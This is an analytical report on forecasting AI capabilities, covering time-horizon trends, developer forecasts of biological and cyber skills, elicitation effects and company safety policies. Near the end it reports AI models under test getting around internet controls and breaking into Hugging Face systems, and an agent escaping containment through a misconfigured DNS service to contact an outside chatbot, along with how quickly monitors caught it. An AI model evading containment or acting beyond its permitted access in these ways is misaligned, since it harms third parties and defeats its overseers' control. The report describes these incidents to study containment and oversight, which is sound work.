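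METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins. The last column shows how long a five-hour time horizon would become after a year of growth at each rate.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

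All three trends are smooth, yet after one year the longest forecast is almost five times the shortest. The choice of tasks also affects the forecast. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks, instead of 131.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, had to choose between such trends in January 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

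This surprise came largely from giving too little weight to the trend since 2024. On the set of tasks METR was using when Cotra made the forecast, time horizons had doubled every 109 days over that period. At that rate, a time horizon of five hours would grow to about 47 hours by the end of December. Some of the surprise may also be noise, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

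The time-horizon scale can also make progress look uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in a model could look like a leap between 2 and 30 minutes, much as it can under exact-match scoring.

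The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 131 days, that would shift the date at which models reach a given task length by about five months.

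METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

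### Indexes of overall ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend. Later that month Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, which makes it less likely that the jump was a fluke in one model's results.

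Cotra had also forecast this index. The best score in January was 154, and Cotra forecast 169 for the end of the year, close to the existing trend of 14 points a year. The best score actually rose 20 points in ten months, when the trend would have given about 12. Epoch can add benchmarks to the index, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable. If they are, the forecast was too low because progress then sped up, rather than because Cotra had underrated the existing trend.

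The pace may not have increased equally for every developer. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

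In October 2026, Google DeepMind said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI, according to the news site Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published in The News International in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

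One model above the trend could mark the start of a faster trend or reflect a single large investment, and forecasters can't tell which until more models are released. The departures from trend in 2026 were changes of pace in an index that was already rising, unlike the curves in the emergence debate that went from chance level to success.

### An accurate average and an undated ability

Like the loss in the quantization model, an index can change steadily even if each skill in it appears suddenly. Suppose an index counts how many of 100 skills the best model has, and the count is now 60 and rises by ten each year. A forecaster who extends the trend will correctly predict 70 next year and 100 in four years. But if one of the 40 missing skills is dangerous and nobody knows the order in which models will learn them, the forecaster can only give that skill a 25% chance of arriving in each of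 those four years.

If models gain 20 skills next year instead of 10, the chance that the dangerous one is among them rises from 25% to 50%. Above-trend performance is therefore a reason to test a model more thoroughly for every dangerous skill, though it doesn't show which of them the model has gained.

Forecasters who do well overall can still be wrong about a skill that matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The forecast for a test of engineering work in AI research was also about right. But forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

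METR's results show the same unevenness within a single model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks and always failed at another third. Its even chance of success at that length was mostly an average of tasks it almost always completed and tasks it almost always failed, so someone interested in a particular task would need to test the model on that task.

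The gaps between fields are larger. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a harmful project would take an expert 100 hours, and the best model has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks. The horizon would need to double about three times to reach 100 hours, which would take 13 months with a doubling time of 131 days. The wait would be 27 months if the model's horizon on this kind of project is ten times shorter than on METR's tasks, but if it is ten times longer, the model can probably do the project already.

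Estimates based on time horizons can be badly wrong. Opus 4.6 failed every attempt at AISI's simulated network attack, which takes a human expert 14 hours, although a 12-hour horizon would suggest that it would succeed in four or five attempts out of ten.

Using a general trend to predict when a particular skill will appear therefore requires measuring how far the skill is ahead of or behind the trend, and repeating the measurement in case the gap changes. The general trend is more useful for deciding how often to test models. With a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon grows 2.6-fold in six months, so a model's failure at a dangerous task in the spring is weak evidence about models released in the autumn.

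## Whether developers foresaw cyber and biological capabilities

When models will gain a particular skill can't be predicted from a general trend alone, but developers have more evidence. They test models before release, and some have published what they expected their next models to be able to do. Comparing those expectations with later results is one way to test premise 3, that dangerous capabilities are abilities of the same kind as addition or answering exam questions.

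### Biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic grades the protections on its models in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic requires ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model that Anthropic can't yet show to be well below that threshold.

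In February 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards not to need them. But the model had given volunteers some help on harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, and its scores on other tests had also risen. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the model's safety document, Anthropic therefore forecast a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

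Three months later the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out.

The forecast was right, partly because Anthropic decided after releasing 3.7 Sonnet to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. The ASL-3 release is therefore better evidence that the company acted on its expectation than that the capability had arrived. The test scores are more informative about capability, but they were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller advance from the same period, improved only modestly and did not come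 near the threshold.

Deciding early let Anthropic develop and refine the protections before it needed them. It put its new filters on 3.7 Sonnet, paid outside hackers to find ways past them, and worked out fixes for the weaknesses they found. Premise 5 rests on the assumption that developers will not have prepared in this way when a capability appears without warning.

In the same month, OpenAI's system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, gave a similar warning that the company's models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI calls this level of capability High, and expected its models to reach it in the near future. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated the expectation on 18 June. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reported that Johannes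 Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, predicted in an interview that week that some successors of the o3 model would reach the High level.

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, and treated it as High in biology, although its scores showed no leap. On 350 questions about fixing virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, and even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%. The agent did improve on very hard questions that depended on finding obscure papers, answering four out of ten where o3 averaged one and a half. Experts who tried it thought it could greatly speed up work for people with laboratory experience, but some of its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced user back by months.

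OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor, but that several together could take a model over the threshold. On this account, the capability was growing gradually, and the difficulty was knowing how much of it was dangerous. More frequent written tests would not have settled that, because high scores may not translate into practical help, as in the laboratory trial with beginners.

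Both companies' warnings were more accurate than outside experts' virology forecast from about the same time, which predicted that the capability would arrive at least five years later than it did. The developers could test models that the outside experts had not seen, which probably mattered more than any special skill at forecasting.

### From finding software flaws to exploiting them

A cyberattack usually requires finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit for it. AI models acquired these two skills at different times.

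In February 2025 OpenAI rated deep research as a Medium risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. In July it found that ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3 at cybersecurity and still below High. One test was a simulated attack on a small online retailer. None of the models could complete it unaided or with hints, but they did so reliably when the testers supplied part of the solution code, so they could already do some of the attack themselves.

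By late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known security flaws. Anthropic wanted a harder test and chose the web browser Firefox. Its researchers were surprised by how many of the browser's past flaws the next model, Opus 4.6, could reproduce. They then asked it to look for new ones, and in two weeks it found 22. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025.

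In several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits, and these worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but that this gap was unlikely to last very long at the current rate of progress.

The gap lasted about a month, until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the same Firefox test, the model wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked it one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and found a complete exploit the next morning. The company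 gave access only to selected partners, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available.

Anthropic correctly predicted the direction of the change but gave no date or size. It may also have known more than an outsider could. In April, Carlini and colleagues described their findings from "the past month", so the company was probably testing Mythos Preview around when it made the prediction. Anyone relying on public information had about four weeks' notice.

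OpenAI's models also improved. By August 2026, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and was treating both as High in cybersecurity as well as biology.

### A jump or a trend

AISI had been measuring cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with many earlier models. Its capture-the-flag exercises ask a model to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

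AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, like METR's but for an 80% chance of success. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, which after a year would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The February estimate had not depended on any single model, since leaving out any one of them still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check could not show whether the next model would follow the trend. In May 2026 AISI considered it unclear whether the two models had started a faster trend or were an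 isolated break. Its tasks were also too short to show how far the models had exceeded the trends.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Someone who had extended the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but it came in April. That is a serious error for anyone planning defences, though much smaller than the Firefox result would suggest.

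The Firefox test exaggerates the change because an exploit either works or doesn't. Suppose each model made 400 attempts and an exploit takes ten independent steps. Opus 4.6's two successes would imply that it got each step right about 59% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 181 would imply about 92%. Accuracy per step would have risen by a little over half, while the number of working exploits rose ninetyfold. But the error rate per step would still have fallen from about 41% to 8% between two models announced a couple of months apart, so all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the jump.

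Carlini and colleagues had models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects and rated the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the lowest two tiers and none at tier 5, while Mythos Preview caused 595 at the lowest two tiers and ten at tier 5. A tester who watched only the lower tiers would have seen the number of crashes more than double. Opus 4.6 had reached tier 3 only once in about 7,000 runs, which gave very little warning that Mythos Preview would reach tier 5 ten times.

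It is harder to say whether the ability to find flaws jumped at all. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

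All of these trends track capability over time, whereas the original claims about emergence concerned scale. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was not surprised that the model was above the trend on a general index of capability. Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so it should benefit from its size as well as a few months' progress in methods. If the same is true of its cyber skills, a forecaster who knew how large the model would be might have predicted much of the increase. Checking this would require plotting cyber scores against training compute. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic call the model's exploit writing a "step-change", but a comparison with previous models can't by itself show whether the change was sharp with respect to scale.

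### Skills that nobody set out to train

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. They attribute these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing software. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI takes a similar view of the wider trend.

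This supports premise 3 and helps forecasters, since progress in ordinary programming should be a sign of progress in hacking, though an imprecise one. Opus 4.6 could already find and fix serious flaws while its success rate at writing exploits without human help was close to zero. Anyone who treated "cyber skill" as a single quantity would have overestimated that model's ability to write exploits or underestimated its ability to find flaws.

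The attack on HAWK is a clearer case of an ability that was discovered only after the model existed. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report was published, according to PostQuantum.com, and nobody had yet put it into use.

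Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 16 weeks before it published the attack on HAWK. In April, Carlini and colleagues had mentioned flaws in cryptography libraries, but those are faults in software, whereas the weakness in HAWK was in the method itself. No one could have forecast this result by giving small models part of a worked solution, because no solution existed. A forecaster could reasonably have expected Mythos Preview to do well at cryptography in general, but that is much less specific than expecting it to break a particular scheme that specialists had failed to break.

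The HAWK result doesn't show that the ability was new in Mythos Preview. An earlier model with the same researcher, 60 hours and $100,000 might have found all or part of the attack. To find out, someone would have to test earlier models under the same conditions.

### How much elicitation changes a score

OpenAI describes its safety tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation, including longer runs, might reveal more. To reduce the risk of underestimating a model, it also tests versions without the usual safety training, since versions with that training might refuse to help and so appear less capable than they are.

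OpenAI's tests of deep research in 2025 give an idea of how large the effect can be. The model attempted more than 100 capture-the-flag exercises, with and without web access. In the columns for 12 attempts, an exercise counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Level of exercise | 12 attempts, no web | 12 attempts, with web | One attempt, with web | One attempt, leaving out runs that found hints or answers online |
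|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With web access, allowing 12 attempts instead of one raised the model's score on the professional exercises from 29.6% to 70%. If they had all been equally hard, 12 attempts would have raised the score to more than 98%, so the model could hardly ever solve some of the exercises.

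Web access also seemed to help a great deal, but much of the gain came from looking up published solutions. Once OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or answers, web access made no clear difference. So although weak elicitation can make a test score too low, the score is not always a lower bound, because leaked answers can make it too high.

In AISI's 2026 tests, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the 32-step network attack with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 16 steps with 100 million. That gain of about six steps was as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview when both had 100 million tokens. Someone who tested the older model with the larger budget and the newer one with the smaller might have seen little or no progress. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected a larger budget to raise it further.

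More training can also change a model's test results even if its name stays the same. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which never completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack. A later version completed it in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI found that the early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks and that the later one, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much better. People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was exceptional partly because they were comparing different versions.

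Sometimes a change in the product makes a model look worse. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on two sets of biology questions, the agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of after a long series of searches and calculations. It then scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio had selected. A tester who didn't notice the change might have concluded that ChatGPT agent was less capable than o3.

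Whether testers see a rare success also depends on how much they spend. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A team that could afford only a few dozen runs would probably have missed the flaw and might have reported that the model could not find it.

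### Being able to attack and being inclined to

All of these tests measure what a model can do when asked. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack the simulated networks and gave it access to them. In Anthropic's tests, people directed the model to find and exploit flaws. Neither set of results is evidence that the model would break into a computer on its own initiative.

The distinction between capability and propensity matters little for misuse, because the attacker supplies the intention, but it is essential to the danger that a model might act against the organisation using it. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers whether a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them on its own, and treats the model's capabilities and propensities separately. A low capability score doesn't imply a low propensity, or the reverse. As in Steinhardt's example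 of deception, a skill might grow steadily without showing up in behaviour until a change in training. Forecasts of cyber skill wouldn't show when that change would come, though they could indicate how much damage it might do.

### Expected, but without a date

One could read this record as showing that people foresaw these capabilities and were unsure only of when they would arrive. In 2021, Steinhardt wrote about an emergent ability to hack. OpenAI had experts test GPT-4's exploits before its release in 2023, and both companies warned about biology months before they strengthened their safeguards. Carlini and colleagues thought no one should be surprised that language models were getting much better at writing exploits, since exploits mostly combine well-known techniques.

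Developers largely foresaw the broad kinds of capability. They named biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers from the beginning and had tests for both. They foresaw particular abilities, such as the attack on HAWK, less well. Uncertainty about when a capability will appear is also a large part of what unforeseeability means. The companies wrote of a "substantial probability", the "near future" and a gap that would not last "very long". These phrases cannot be scored the way Hypermind's forecasts were, and a company that regularly warns of dangerous capabilities in the near future will eventually be right even if it cannot predict when they will appear.

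The amount of notice also mattered more for cyberattacks than for biology. Anthropic could prepare filters for Opus 4 in three months because it controlled both the model and the safeguards. Defending against Mythos Preview required thousands of repairs to other people's software. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and a month's warning could not have reduced that share much. Anthropic gave defenders more time by limiting access to the model. This would not have been possible if the first model with these skills had come from a developer that publishes its models' parameters.

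## How safety rules and official assessments allow for unforeseen capabilities

Developers have not been able to say exactly when their models will gain dangerous capabilities, so their safety rules have to work without that prediction. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such rules, in September 2023. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not release it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards were in place. Someone still has to notice a capability in time, and how often they need to test for it depends on how much it can grow between tests.

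### A test at every fourfold increase

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for signs of the next safety level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. For example, if a developer doubles the compute and also finds a method worth another doubling, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic tracked effective compute through general measures of capability, such as loss on a test set.

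A run could still overshoot a dangerous level, because developers train models in discrete sizes and good tests take time. Anthropic therefore aimed for its tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model just avoids the warning at one test and has four times the compute by the next. It would then be at two-thirds of the dangerous amount, and its compute could grow another 1.5-fold before reaching that amount.

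Here is an invented example with two skills. A score of 60% is dangerous on either test, and the warning level is 34%.

| Effective compute at the test | Steady skill | Sudden skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 32% | 2% |
| 16 | 52% | 75% |

The steady skill rises by ten points with each doubling. It triggers the warning at the third test and would not become dangerous until effective compute reached about 28. The sudden skill stays at 2% until effective compute reaches 10, then jumps to 75%. The margin gives no protection against this jump, because the skill crosses the whole margin between two tests. If that happened, the policy required Anthropic to lock down access to the model's parameters immediately and decide whether to delete them.

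A skill can also overshoot without a jump. The warning level of 34% gives a sixfold margin only if the score rises by ten points per doubling. At 20 points per doubling, a model that scores 33% at one test will score 73% at the next. Anthropic defined its margin in compute, but a tester needs it as a score, and converting compute into a score requires forecasting that particular skill. Such forecasts were hard to make, and even the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues predicted jumps at most 4.3 times ahead in compute, which is less than the sixfold margin.

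Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. These non-binding forecasts were for executives and the board. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had indicated, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check how existing ones were using it. But the company did not expect its tests to be comprehensive, so a capability that nobody had thought to test for could go unnoticed.

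### Dropping the sixfold margin

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It lacked techniques to predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved "more smoothly with scale", but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Less than three years earlier, Ganguli and colleagues at the same company had warned that performance on particular tasks could change abruptly. Smooth improvement is also only partly reassuring, because a skill that improves steadily can still pass the margin if it improves faster than expected.

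According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 revision replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect test results. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because teams had been testing often at the expense of testing well. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, Anthropic now had the burden of making a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, as its decision on Claude Opus 4 later showed.

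Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a similar margin but doesn't set a fixed number for it. The alert thresholds in its early-warning tests are meant to flag models that may reach a dangerous level of ability before the next round of tests. Whoever sets these thresholds must again make an assumption about how fast that ability can grow.

### The February 2026 rewrite

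When Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy in February, it said that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic said it had trouble interpreting its tests, but it did not report that any capability had risen too suddenly for a test to catch.

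Competition was another reason for the rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

The July 2026 version commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic may choose to pause at other times too. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three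 to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, since an unrealistic promise offers little protection even when people have planned around it.

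The current reporting schedule is set in months instead of multiples of compute. In an example from the policy, developers triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute would grow threefold in six months, which is less than the old test interval. If the rate of progress doubled, it would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, which is more than the old margin. Safety would then depend largely on the separate analyses, which Anthropic has to publish only if it judges that a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks.

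### Reviews before staff or customers use a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, uses two levels of capability. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

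Reviews before release do little about harm that a model causes earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for cybersecurity skills got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, also reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

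OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI doubts it can make one as rigorous for AI because of "the emergent complexity at each new level" of capability.

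OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage. The move from research to staff use matters a great deal because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on a model's good behaviour alone. Containment can limit the harm from abilities that nobody has listed, which a test of virology or hacking can't do, but engineers still have to anticipate how a model might get out. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on these measures, describes how an agent got out on 20 September by using a badly configured DNS service, which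 matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

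### Forecasts for regulators and the International AI Safety Report

Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates are easier to check than phrases such as Anthropic's "substantial probability" or OpenAI's "near future".

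However, a developer can estimate dates only for the tiers it has defined, so its estimates leave out unlisted abilities. The code therefore also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. OpenAI's framework, which explains how the company meets such requirements, also allows for evidence from outside research, expert consultation and monitoring after release. Monitoring can reveal an ability that no forecast covered, but only after people have access to the model.

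The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2026) emphasizes sudden jumps less than the arguments of 2023 did, and its definition of emergent capabilities doesn't require them. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably show how a system will perform in use.

The new wording fits the evidence on biology better, since companies had trouble interpreting high scores rather than explaining sudden jumps. But the report's claim that emergent capabilities are hard to predict even with full information about the training is broad. Researchers have predicted when induction heads form, and have used much smaller models to predict a jump in mathematics scores. Such successes are still rare, and none concerns a dangerous capability.

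### Precaution before training or waiting for evidence

These rules show what the people who wrote them feared, but they aren't evidence that the fears were correct. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, but these companies followed an existing example rather than each discovering that capabilities arrive without warning. In its first policy, Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation of models would need stronger safeguards. That generation did not need them, and Anthropic first used them 20 months after publishing the policy.

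If nobody knows when a dangerous capability will arrive, one reasonable conclusion is that developers should have safeguards in place before training. The argument is strongest when the damage happens before release, as at Hugging Face, or cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Some safeguards, including containment, protection against theft and limits on access, work without a forecast.

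But some unforeseen capability is always possible, so precautionary reasoning would forbid every training run unless the rule also has a threshold, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. Choosing that number requires evidence about what models of different sizes can do. More specific safeguards are also hard to design for abilities that no model has yet, which is why Anthropic left its levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

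The opposite conclusion is that, because most progress is gradual, rules can wait until tests show that a capability is close. This avoids restricting models that turn out to be harmless, and it works if the warning comes early enough to prepare. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, a sixfold margin gives about ten months if a test falls exactly at the warning level. If the warning comes as late as the fourfold interval between tests allows, only about two months remain.

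A developer can gain time by pausing, but its rivals' models will keep improving. Three months was enough for Anthropic to refine its biology filters, but repairing other people's software takes much longer. A rule triggered by a test result might therefore be adequate for biology but come too late for cyberattacks, and it will never be triggered by a capability that has no test.
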